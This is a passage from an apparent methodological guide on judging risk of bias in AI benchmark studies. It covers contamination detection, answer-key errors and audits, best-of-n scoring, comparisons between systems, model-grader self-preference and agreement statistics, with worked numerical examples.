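- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses another language model to write the comparison set. A typical benchmark is too small to train that model well.
- CoDeC gives the model other examples from the same dataset and measures whether they help. They help less if the model already knows the material, but also if it knows closely related material.

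In one experiment, Zarzecki and colleagues limited the data to roughly the size of a benchmark and tested each detector on 32 cases, half of which the models had trained on. LLM Dataset Inference classified 28 correctly, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference 12 and CoDeC 16. CoDeC labelled all 32 as seen, so it did not distinguish seen data from unseen data.

A newer detector, described in *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026), needs only a model's output, not its internal probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. It checks whether examples from the same dataset change the model's predictions of selected words. In tests on 11 open models with known training data, it ranked a dataset the model had been trained on above one it hadn't about 95% of the time. The datasets not used in training were also newer, so differences in subject or style may have made the two kinds easier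 to tell apart.

The same detector did not work well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as a chatbot would instead of continuing the text, so Lau and colleagues consider those results unreliable. The results for two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6 were also unclear. MMLU, a set of exam questions that has been public for years, scored no higher than recent control texts on any of the five models. This does not rule out contamination, because a strong model predicts such text well even without having seen it, which leaves the detector little to measure. The developers of two of the five models had not published a training cutoff, so Lau and colleagues could not be sure that the control texts were absent from those models' training data.

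*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that small changes in wording can alter a detector's result. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that most detectors can perform at close to chance on reasoning models, even though contamination still inflates the models' scores. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data remain the most reliable evidence.

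### When "unclear" is the right rating

Outsiders can almost never inspect a commercial model's training text, but appraisers can often judge the risk of contamination from dates. Rating every test of a commercial model "unclear" would give the same rating to a test on last week's questions and a test on a benchmark that has been online for six years. The following ratings for contamination seem reasonable, though nobody has tested whether appraisers would apply them consistently.

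| What the appraiser knows | Rating |
|---|---|
| The authors wrote new questions after the model's published cutoff, and it had no web access | Low |
| The training text is open, and a search that included near-copies found no overlap | Low |
| The questions and answers were on popular websites for years before the cutoff, and the authors took no precautions | High, if the likely effect is large enough to matter |
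| The developer has not published a cutoff, and the questions appeared shortly before the model | Unclear |
| The authors used a private test set but do not say whether earlier tests had exposed it | Unclear |

A negative result from a contamination detector should not change a rating from "unclear" to "low". A positive result can support a "high" rating if the dates also make exposure likely and the researchers checked the detector's false-positive rate. Lau and colleagues themselves say that a model's output alone cannot prove that developers used particular data.

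The high rating in the third row does not require proof that exposure changed the score. A risk-of-bias rating concerns what is likely, and an appraiser rarely has proof of any other bias either. Some reviewers will still object, and Singh's distinction between exposure and a changed score supports them. The size of the score also matters. A model that scores 6% on an old benchmark cannot have gained more than six percentage points from contamination, and a gain that small may not affect the review's conclusion.

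The appraiser should judge a comparison between models separately from the individual scores. Suppose a review compares two models on a benchmark published in March 2025. The first has a training cutoff in January 2025 and scores 74%, and the second has a cutoff in January 2026 and scores 79%. The first score is at low risk from contamination. The second could be several points too high because the model may have seen the questions in training, which could account for its five-point lead. The appraiser should therefore rate the difference at high risk, even if each score would be acceptable on its own.

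## Checking the answer key and how it is documented

Mistakes in the answer key usually lower a system's score, whereas leakage usually raises it. These mistakes can also favour one system over another. To judge the risk, an appraiser has to know how the researchers made the key. Papers often leave this out, so Kell and colleagues rated the risk from answers "unclear" in most of the studies they reviewed.

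### What a paper should report

PROBAST+AI has four signalling questions about outcomes, numbered 3.1 to 3.4. AQAT:RoB has two subdomains for reference answers, source and selection. The table matches these questions and subdomains to the facts an appraiser needs.

| What the paper should report | Closest question in PROBAST+AI | Closest part of AQAT:RoB |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers, and their expertise | 3.1 "Were outcomes defined and assessed appropriately?" | Source |
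| What they worked from, such as a guideline or a laboratory result, and its date | 3.1, and 3.4 on whether the interval between predictors and outcome was appropriate | Source |
| How many people answered each question, and how they settled disagreements | 3.1 | Source, or selection if several answers were valid |
| Whether they treated every question the same way | 3.2 "Were outcomes defined and assessed in a similar way for all participants?" | None |
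| Whether they saw the system's output | 3.3 "Were outcome assessments made without use or knowledge of predictor data?" | None |
| How anyone looked for errors, and what they changed | None | None |

Two of the PROBAST+AI questions need rewording for question-answering systems. The predictor data in question 3.3 would be the test question itself, which the people writing the key have to read, so the appraiser should ask instead whether they wrote the key without seeing the system's answers. For question 3.4, the appraiser can ask whether the key's answers were still correct when the researchers ran the test. If the key were based on a 2022 guideline, for example, a system would be marked wrong for giving the updated dose from a 2026 revision.

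The appraiser should also note what any check of the key covered. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading text, describes its check in detail. Six annotators from the research group examined a sample of 150 questions, with two annotators per question, and both approved 149. The paper states openly that they assumed the source facts were correct and checked only whether the texts supplied with each question fitted the intended answer. The result is good evidence that the researchers assembled the questions properly, but no evidence that the facts are right.

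### How wrong entries change a score

Suppose 10% of the entries in an answer key are wrong, a system is as accurate on those questions as on the rest, and its wrong answers never match the wrong entries. The system then earns a mark only when both its answer and the entry are correct, so its measured accuracy is 0.9 times its true accuracy. A system with a true accuracy of 90% scores 81%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 72%. The better system still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from ten percentage points to nine.

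In practice, a wrong answer sometimes matches a wrong entry in the key. In a yes-or-no test it always does when the entry is wrong, because there is only one wrong option. The two systems would then score 82% and 74%. The weaker one gains more because it has more wrong answers that can earn a mark by accident. With four options and random mistakes, the scores would be 81.3% and 72.7%.

Mistakes in the answer key do more damage if they are concentrated in difficult questions, where its writers are most likely to make them. Suppose two systems correctly answer the same 80 of 100 questions, and the better one also correctly answers ten harder questions. If the key has ten mistakes, all on those harder questions, both systems score 80%.

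### Systems that have learned the key's mistakes

A system that has learned the wrong answers in the key gains an unfair advantage. Suppose 10% of the key is wrong, and a system reproduces every wrong entry but answers only 80% of the correctly keyed questions correctly. It scores 0.9 × 80% + 10% = 82%, one point more than the system whose true accuracy is 90%. Its true accuracy is only 72%, because it gets every wrongly keyed question wrong.

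A system can learn such mistakes through contamination, or from training questions whose answers came from the same faulty process. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of faulty training answers in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. (This Ye is not the developer of AQAT:RoB.) They used MedCalc-Bench, in which models calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes, and trained one model on its original answers and another on recomputed ones. The second model was 13.5 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 16.6) on questions that physicians had answered.

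SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a system must repair a real fault in an open-source program. A repair counts as correct if it passes automated tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the program's release notes.

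An appraiser can sometimes detect this from the score alone. If an audit has found that 10% of a key is wrong, a system that scores 95% must have matched wrong entries on at least 5% of the questions. In a yes-or-no test, some of those matches would be accidental, but in a test with free-text answers they suggest the system has seen the key or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) also treats unusually high agreement with mislabelled items as a possible sign of contamination.

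### Incorporation bias

Incorporation bias occurs when the output of the system under test helps to determine the correct answer. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging*, found a clear case among 16 studies of programs that look for abnormalities in brain scans. In one study, the program's output had informed the reference standard, and they rated that study at high risk of bias and left it out of their meta-analysis.

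Suppose a program classifies 850 of 1,000 scans correctly. The radiologists who write the answer key can see its output, and they accept 50 of its 150 mistakes. Its measured accuracy is then 90%, although its true accuracy is 85%. If the radiologists had made 50 mistakes independently of the program, its measured accuracy would have been about 81.5%. The key has 50 wrong entries in both cases, so an appraiser who knows only the key's error rate cannot tell whether the measured accuracy is too high or too low.

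A related model can cause a similar problem. MedCalc-Bench used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each patient's notes, and scripts then calculated a score from those facts. Anyone who tests GPT-4 on this benchmark may therefore be marking it against its own misreadings. A newer model that reads the notes correctly loses marks wherever GPT-4 misread them. According to Ye and colleagues, the original key understates the accuracy of recent leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

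System output can also influence a key by determining which entries people check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged multiple-choice questions that no more than one of the tested models had answered correctly. The researchers compared these with the original exam materials and corrected two entries. Both corrections may well be right, but this kind of check tends to raise scores because it finds only errors that lowered them, leaving in place any that credited wrong answers. Two corrections among 73 multiple-choice questions can change any model's score by at most 2.7 points. A fairer check would have included a random sample of the other questions.

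If the researchers finished the answer key before the system existed, the appraiser can rule out that the system directly influenced the key. But developers could still have built the benchmark's answers into the system. McGregor and colleagues list this among their failure modes and give it a severity of 0.9 out of 1.

### What audits of benchmarks have found

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

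- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected repairs that worked. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One description mentioned a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks outside the audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, which left little room to measure further progress.

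OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 27.4% broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so models must have passed about a tenth of the tasks even though those tasks were broken. One explanation is that some tests are too lenient, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

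Audits of other benchmarks have used different methods. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, combined experts' reviews with models' answers to check Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) includes a close reading of some of that exam's physics questions. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports an automated audit of questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used human relabellings of ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to test image recognition.

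| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | All 1,047 test questions in MedCalc-Bench | At least 27% of answers probably wrong or impossible to calculate |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 668 accepted unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 16 answers incorrect or physically impossible |
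| *Position Matters More Than Channel* | 827 questions from MMLU-Pro | 93 answers (11.2%) disputed |
| Guo | 50,000 ImageNet validation images | 11.1% of labels wrong |

These figures are not comparable, because the audits counted different things. For example, Zhai and colleagues revised ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) distinguishes between wrong keys, faulty grading, ambiguous questions and questions that test the wrong ability. An appraiser who cites an audit should say which of these the audit counted.

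The effect on scores also varies. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original statement or answer was faulty. For MedCalc-Bench, multiplying an error rate of 27% by a true accuracy of 60% to 85% gives a loss of 16 to 23 points, which matches the loss the audit found.

Most of these audits cover answer keys that accept wrong answers in less detail. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes how one team added many tests to HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and found that the original tests had accepted incorrect programs. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and reports that they would have rejected many of them. But maintainers may reject a working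 repair for its style, so not every rejection shows a mistake in the key.

### How far to trust an audit

Auditors often begin with questions that every model gets wrong, because mistakes in the answer key are common there. Guo found that among the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% of those with a clear human verdict had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall. A benchmark that keeps only the questions current models fail will therefore tend to accumulate mistakes in its answer key. An appraiser should look for an independent check of the answers whenever researchers have selected questions this way.

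An entry in the answer key can be correct even if every model misses the question. *FinExam-10K* (2026) describes 188 finance questions that all 17 models missed, 75% of which lacked some of the context needed to answer them. On 41 questions, all the models chose the same wrong option, which could indicate either a mistake in the key or a common misconception. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed, and describes them only as "warranting review" because no independent clinician had assessed them.

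Land used a statistical method to flag items based on the pattern of models' answers, and found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The method is therefore a good way to decide which items people should check first, but it does not establish the correct answers.

Recomputed answers can be wrong too. For MedCalc-Bench, Ye and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each question and accepted an answer if at least four runs agreed, but runs of one model can easily share a mistake. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 questions chosen from those where the two keys differed most, in most cases without seeing either key. They agreed with 74% of the recomputed answers and 20% of the originals. The recomputed key is clearly better on these questions, but still wrong on about a quarter of them. Neither percentage describes the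 whole benchmark, because the questions were not a representative sample.

Human audits also disagree. Guo compared two relabellings of ImageNet. The share of original labels judged wrong was 11.1% in one and 15.7% in the other, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

### How many people should check each answer

Because individual radiologists make mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues rated a brain-scan study at high risk of bias if fewer than two radiologists had assessed the images for the reference standard. Five of the 16 studies failed this test because they relied on the report written during the patient's routine care.

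Even rare mistakes in the answer key can distort a program's measured accuracy when a condition is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have bleeding in the brain. A single radiologist misses five of them and wrongly reports bleeding in nine others, so the key lists 104 cases. A program that truly detects 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of other scans will flag about 86 of those 104, for a measured detection rate of 83%. The radiologist was wrong about only 1.4% of the scans, but the program appears to miss 17% of bleeds when it actually misses 10%.

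However, ordinary reports may be more accurate than this. Two of the five studies rechecked scans on which the program and the radiologist disagreed. In one, the radiologists had missed bleeding in 4 of 347 cases. In the other, they had missed it in 2 of 5,965, and in all 59 cases where only the radiologist had reported bleeding, the radiologist was right. Neither check would have revealed mistakes that the program and the radiologist had both made.

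Having several reviewers does not guarantee a good key either. Three engineers independently reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and OpenAI still found faults in at least 82 tasks. The reviewers may have shared blind spots or found it hard to imagine every valid fix.

A second reader is most useful for disputed answers. For *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026), a single reader worked out the answers to classroom polls from lecture transcripts. A second reading of the 90 questions on which most students had disagreed with the key led to 28 corrections, nearly a third of the disputed answers and about 5% of the 539 in the key. The other answers received no second reading.

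The two-radiologist rule is therefore a sensible prompt for closer checking, but a study that breaks it isn't necessarily at high risk of bias. One radiologist's reading that surgery later confirmed may be better than the opinion of two radiologists who discussed the scan before deciding. Under the guidance from Moons and colleagues, an appraiser could answer "probably no" for a single reader without rating the domain at high risk of bias, depending on how often one reader is likely to be wrong and how much that would change the score.

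### A bad key and an undocumented one

A well-documented answer key can still contain mistakes. MedCalc-Bench explains how its developers used GPT-4, and this openness helped the auditors find the mistakes in its key. A paper may also say almost nothing about a key that is excellent.

If the paper does not document how its answer key was checked, the appraiser should look at the article that introduced the benchmark, its later versions and any audits. The version matters because developers sometimes correct a key after publication. MedCalc-Bench, for example, had two updates after the version that Ye and colleagues audited. If these sources do not help either, the rating is usually "unclear". Ye's guidance for AQAT:RoB gives that rating for missing or partial reporting. PROBAST+AI allows more inference, with "no information" as a last resort.

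The following ratings are suggestions that apply both principles.

| What the appraiser knows | Rating for the key |
|---|---|
| "Experts" wrote the answers, and nothing else is available | Unclear |
| Two specialists worked separately from a current guideline, and a third settled disagreements | Low |
| The paper does not mention whether the writers saw the system's output, but they published the key years before the system existed | Low for incorporation bias |
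| The paper says nothing about the key, but an audit of the same version found a quarter of the answers wrong | High |
| A language model wrote the answers to difficult medical questions, and the paper describes no check by people | High, unless other evidence supports the answers |
| The authors changed many answers after seeing the system's results and do not say how they chose them | High |

In the last two rows, missing information counts against the paper because the reported facts already make bias likely and only an unreported safeguard could have prevented it. In the first row, the appraiser has no particular reason to expect a mistake. Rating every paper with missing information "high" would hide this difference.

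As with contamination, the rating can depend on which result the review uses. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong at random, a score of 76% may be too low by about four points, but a comparison between two systems will change much less. The appraiser could rate the score at high risk and the comparison at low risk, if neither system is likely to have learned the mistakes.

### Questions with several defensible answers

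Some questions have more than one right answer, and if the key lists only one, a model that gives another will be marked wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes an engineering question about metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The key is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that assumes one million will lose the mark even if its reasoning is faultless.

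A model's answer may differ from the key only in wording. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, had marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key contained an underscore between the words. Its developers converted eleven such questions to multiple choice. On one, the share of models answering correctly rose from 0% to 96%, though some of this rise may be because the list of options made the question easier.

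Ye recommends that researchers choose the standard, such as a guideline or expert consensus, in advance and justify the choice. The appraiser should then check whether the key accepts every answer that meets this standard. For a photograph that shows both a dog and a ball, the key could accept either label. Guo tried this with part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, by accepting every class that human relabellers had found in each image. The best model's score changed by one point, and the leading models moved by up to two places in the ranking.

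Preference labels are harder to check, because people can disagree about which answer is better without either being wrong. The HH-RLHF dataset records which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. In an audit of its test data, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports that one AI judge confirmed 191 labeling mistakes, but at least two of three judges agreed on only 118 and all three on 38. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how strict each judge was about calling a label wrong.

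For such tasks, a paper should report how often the people who made the key agreed. If two doctors choose the same treatment in 75% of cases, a system that agrees with each of them in 74% is doing about as well as another doctor would. Calling that figure "74% accuracy" would wrongly imply that the system was wrong in about a quarter of cases. The appraiser should treat the figure as a measure of agreement and ask for separate results on the cases where the doctors agreed.

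## Checking how answers were produced, graded and analysed

Even with realistic questions, no leakage and a sound answer key, a score can mislead because of how the researchers ran the system, graded its answers or analysed the results.

### Producing the answers

An appraiser needs to know the exact prompt, the tools the system could use, the model version, its settings and the number of attempts at each question. Extra help in the prompt inflates a score, as in the earlier example of a treatment guideline pasted into every prompt. Web search is fair if users have it too, unless the answers to the test questions are online.

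A product's name does not always identify the model behind it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks such as counting the mugs in a photograph. It left out Gemini 3.5 Flash because requests for that model were by then going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A team that missed this would have published Gemini 3.6 Flash's score as Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Scores can differ a lot between versions. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 85.7% of the questions correctly on a single try, and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4%.

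### Several attempts at one question

Suppose a system answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gets five independent attempts. The chance that all five fail is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%, so a team that grades only the best attempt would report a score of 99%, even though the system gives ordinary users a wrong answer four times in ten. If the team required all five attempts to be right, the score would be about 8%.

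Real attempts are rarely independent. If a system always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, it scores 60% by all three methods. An appraiser therefore needs the results of each attempt to convert a best-of-five score into a single-try score.

Choosing among a system's attempts is fair if users can choose in the same way. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate five repairs and keep one that passes, but a patient who receives five different answers about a drug has no way to pick the correct one. A system can also take a majority vote among its own answers, and users would benefit too because this requires no answer key. On yes-or-no questions, a vote among five independent attempts would raise accuracy from 60% to 68%.

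Kelly and colleagues measured how much the counting method affects scores. Their test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and they ran each model six times on every question. If a model answers a question correctly in five of the six runs, its single-try score for that question is 83%. Its score for getting at least one of four runs right is 100%, because any four of the six runs include a success. Its consistency score, which requires all four runs to be right, is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs are entirely correct.

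The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and 94% to 98% when all four tries at a question had to be right. When all four tries at each of a question's four variants had to be right, they averaged 86%. If the 16 answers were independent and each had a 97% chance of being correct, that figure would be about 61%, so the failures must be concentrated on particular questions. The test included only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% doesn't estimate performance on easy questions in general.

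Neither figure is biased if the paper states what the figure measures. A single-try score of 97% is misleading if the paper presents it as evidence that users can rely on the system every time.

Appraisers seem to find answer selection hard to judge. In the pilot of AQAT:RoB, pairs of physicians agreed on its rating only 68.8% of the time, the lowest agreement for any part of the form. Ye calls the answer selection part experimental. Reviewers should decide before they start which attempt, or which average of attempts, they will extract from each paper.

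### Comparing systems

A comparison between two accurate scores can still be unfair if one system was tuned more than the other. Suppose that adjusting the prompt on separate development questions improves any system by about four points. A team does this for its own system but runs an existing system with a default prompt. Its own system scores 78% and the existing one scores 75%. With the same tuning, the existing system would have scored about 79%, which is higher than the team's own. The appraiser should check how many prompts and settings the team tried for each system.

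Many current models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much working the model generates before it answers. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting on the measure that requires all 16 answers to be right. Running every model at low effort would not make a comparison fair, because GPT-6.2 Astra lost 18 to 20 points at that setting, while Gemini 4 Neon's score changed by only about one point.

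A weak baseline is a comparison system that is easy to beat, such as a two-year-old model. Both scores may be correct, but they support only the claim that the new system beats that model. An appraiser should reject the broader claim that it beats existing systems.

Comparisons between AI systems and people are misleading when the people work under worse conditions. If a system receives a patient's full record and doctors receive a one-page summary and two minutes per case, some of the system's lead will be due to the extra information and time. Kelly's team avoided this problem. Their volunteers worked at their own pace, and neither they nor the models could use a calculator or search the web.

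The selection of questions can also favour humans or models. The volunteers answered 80.3% of the candidate questions correctly. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of four volunteers had solved, and human accuracy on the final set was 90.8%. They had also chosen the questions because models failed them, which lowers the models' scores. Kelly and colleagues therefore compare only which kinds of question each group finds hard, not their overall scores.

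Testing the systems under unequal conditions does not bias the new system's own score, so the appraiser should record it as a risk of bias in the difference between the systems. PROBAST+AI has no question about such comparisons because appraisers complete it separately for each model. QUADAS-C covers comparisons of diagnostic tests.

### People as graders

Graders need the right background for each quality they judge, so one study may need several kinds of grader. Ye gives the example of a chatbot for the general public whose readability is judged only by people with advanced degrees, who will probably find its answers easier to read than most users would.

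Graders who know which answers came from the AI system may mark them up or down because of what they think of AI. Removing the names may not be enough to blind the graders. If the chatbot writes 300 words with bullet points and a closing reminder to see a doctor, while the doctors write three plain sentences, a grader will soon learn to tell them apart. Ye suggests asking graders whether they could identify the AI-generated answers. If half the answers came from the AI system and half from doctors, and graders guess the source correctly 85% of the time, the blinding has probably failed.

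This check can mislead, because graders who expected one source to give better answers may have guessed correctly when it did. Their opinion of the answers would then have influenced the guess, rather than the guess influencing their opinion. Asking graders what gave the source away helps to distinguish these cases. Researchers can also put all the answers into one format to make the source harder to guess, but this removes real differences if clear layout is one of the qualities under test.

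### Language models as graders

Many researchers now use a language model to grade answers because human grading is slow and expensive. The main concerns are whether these models give higher grades to their own answers or to longer ones, and whether their grades match those given by people.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. This comparison doesn't penalise a model for ranking its own answers highly when the other models also rank them highly.

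All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names reduced the average by only 0.09 places, which suggests that the models respond to style or content rather than the names. Hiding names therefore does little to prevent this bias when a model is the grader. Models also favoured answers from their own company's other model, so a grader from the same family is not independent.

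Models used as graders can favour their own answers even when the criteria are precise yes-or-no questions. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it was their own. On HealthBench, the preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, though the reference there was a majority vote of five models, not physicians' judgements. Using a panel of graders from different companies reduced the preference but did not remove it.

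Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this apparent preference is ordinary error, because a model that cannot answer a question is also likely to be unsure which of two answers is better. They took cases where the grader's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with an equally bad answer from a different model. The graders often chose that answer too. On average, this kind of error accounted for 89.6% of the preference found with the methods of four earlier studies, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant after correcting for it.

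In the largest effect that Ansari and colleagues found, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers almost three places higher than the other seven models did. Random error does not explain this, because the other models placed those answers between fourth and fifth on average, close to the middle, and ranking at random would have left them roughly there. GPT-5.6 Sol may apply a different standard, and nobody can yet say whose ranking is closer to the truth because the physicians' review is incomplete. Either way, a paper that uses GPT-5.6 Sol to compare its own answers with those of other models is at high risk of bias unless people have checked the result.

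The evidence that graders favour longer answers is mixed. In Ansari's study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 graders and 541,000 judgements, reports a length bias of less than 0.011 for every grader, far below earlier estimates.

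These results may conflict partly because longer answers often contain more useful information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes an experiment that separated length from useful information. When the longer answer was more complete, all five graders preferred it at least 88% of the time. When it only added filler, some graders still preferred it, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one. An appraiser should therefore look for a check on the particular grader the researchers used.

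### How well model graders agree with people

Two graders can often agree by chance when most answers are good. If each passes 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. If two graders with the same pass rates agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. *Reliability without Validity* reports that raw agreement exceeded the chance-corrected figure by 33 to 41 points for all 21 graders.

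*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies that used model graders. Ten of them reported a kappa for agreement with experts, ranging from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. That is fairly strong agreement, but teams whose grader did badly may have been less likely to report a kappa. Agreement also depends on which experts the grader has to match. One grader's raw agreement was 83% when matching any one expert was enough, and 51% when it had to match the majority.

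Other 2026 results are less favourable. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), model graders and clinicians judged the same 50 responses, and the graders' kappa with the stricter clinician ranged from 0.26 to 0.56. GPT-5.5 alone passed 17 responses that this clinician considered inappropriate. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users showing signs of psychosis, three graders had an overall kappa of 0.56 to 0.75. Kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so a grader with a good overall kappa can still be unreliable on a particular criterion.

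*DeepSurvey* (2026), a study of automatically written research surveys, found that agreement (kappa) was 0.65 between the model grader and experts and 0.70 between the experts themselves, so replacing the model with another expert would have gained little.

Scores can be too high even when agreement is high. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 70%. One grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. It grades 93.5% of the answers correctly and gives the system a score of 69.5%, because its mistakes almost cancel out. Another grader accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones. It grades 91% of the answers correctly but gives the system a score of 79%. The appraiser should look for both error rates, ideally for each system separately, from a random sample that blinded experts also graded.

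### Missing answers and the choice of metric

Moons and colleagues cover missing data in evaluation question 4.3. If a paper gives the number of questions that the system failed to answer, the appraiser can calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. In the earlier example, a chatbot left 40 of 200 questions unanswered and got 128 of the others right. Its score is 64% if the missing answers all count as wrong, and 84% if they all count as right.

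Whether a missing answer should count as wrong depends on the cause. A refusal leaves the user without help, but a failure of the researchers' own software gives no information about the model. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its score on the strictest measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. They also tried counting every refusal, cut-off answer and technical failure as correct, and only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking.

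Researchers who choose a metric after seeing the results can pick the most flattering one. Suppose experts rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5, giving 40% of them a 4 or 5 and another 35% a 3. The share of "acceptable" answers is 40% if the cut-off is 4 and 75% if it is 3. A team that compares two equally good systems on ten independent metrics has a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference by luck. The best safeguard is a dated protocol that names the main metric. Without one, the appraiser can check whether the abstract and the methods section emphasise the same result.

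A metric chosen in advance can still be unsuitable. Question 4.7 in PROBAST+AI is whether researchers evaluated predictive performance appropriately, for example by checking calibration (how closely predicted risks match what happens). A model that predicts double each patient's true risk still ranks the patients correctly, so a measure based only on ranking would not reveal the error.

### Rare cases in the test set

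Question 4.4 is about class imbalance. As the earlier example of a disease that affects 2% of people showed, an artificially balanced test set makes a positive result look more reliable than it is. Take a filter that catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of messages are harmful in ordinary use, the share of flagged messages that really are harmful is:

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.25

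Overall accuracy, by contrast, rises from 87.5% in a balanced test to 94.7% in ordinary use, because most messages are harmless and the filter classifies those more accurately. The 80% and 5% do not depend on the mix, so if a paper reports them, the appraiser can recalculate the other figures for a realistic mix. This works only if the harmful messages in the test are typical of those in ordinary use.

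### Which faults more questions would fix

If a system gets 80 of 100 test questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 72% to 88%. The width of that interval is a measure of imprecision. The table shows how the results for a system with a true accuracy of 80% change when researchers also introduce a bias, and when they use 10,000 questions instead.

| What the researchers did | Average score | Typical interval, 100 questions | Typical interval, 10,000 questions |
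|---|---|---|---|
| Graded one attempt at every question correctly | 80% | 72% to 88% | 79.2% to 80.8% |
| Kept the better of two independent attempts | 96% | 92% to 100% | 95.6% to 96.4% |
| Dropped half of the questions that the system got wrong | 89% | 82% to 95% | 88.2% to 89.5% |
| Used a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers | 86% | 79% to 93% | 85.3% to 86.7% |

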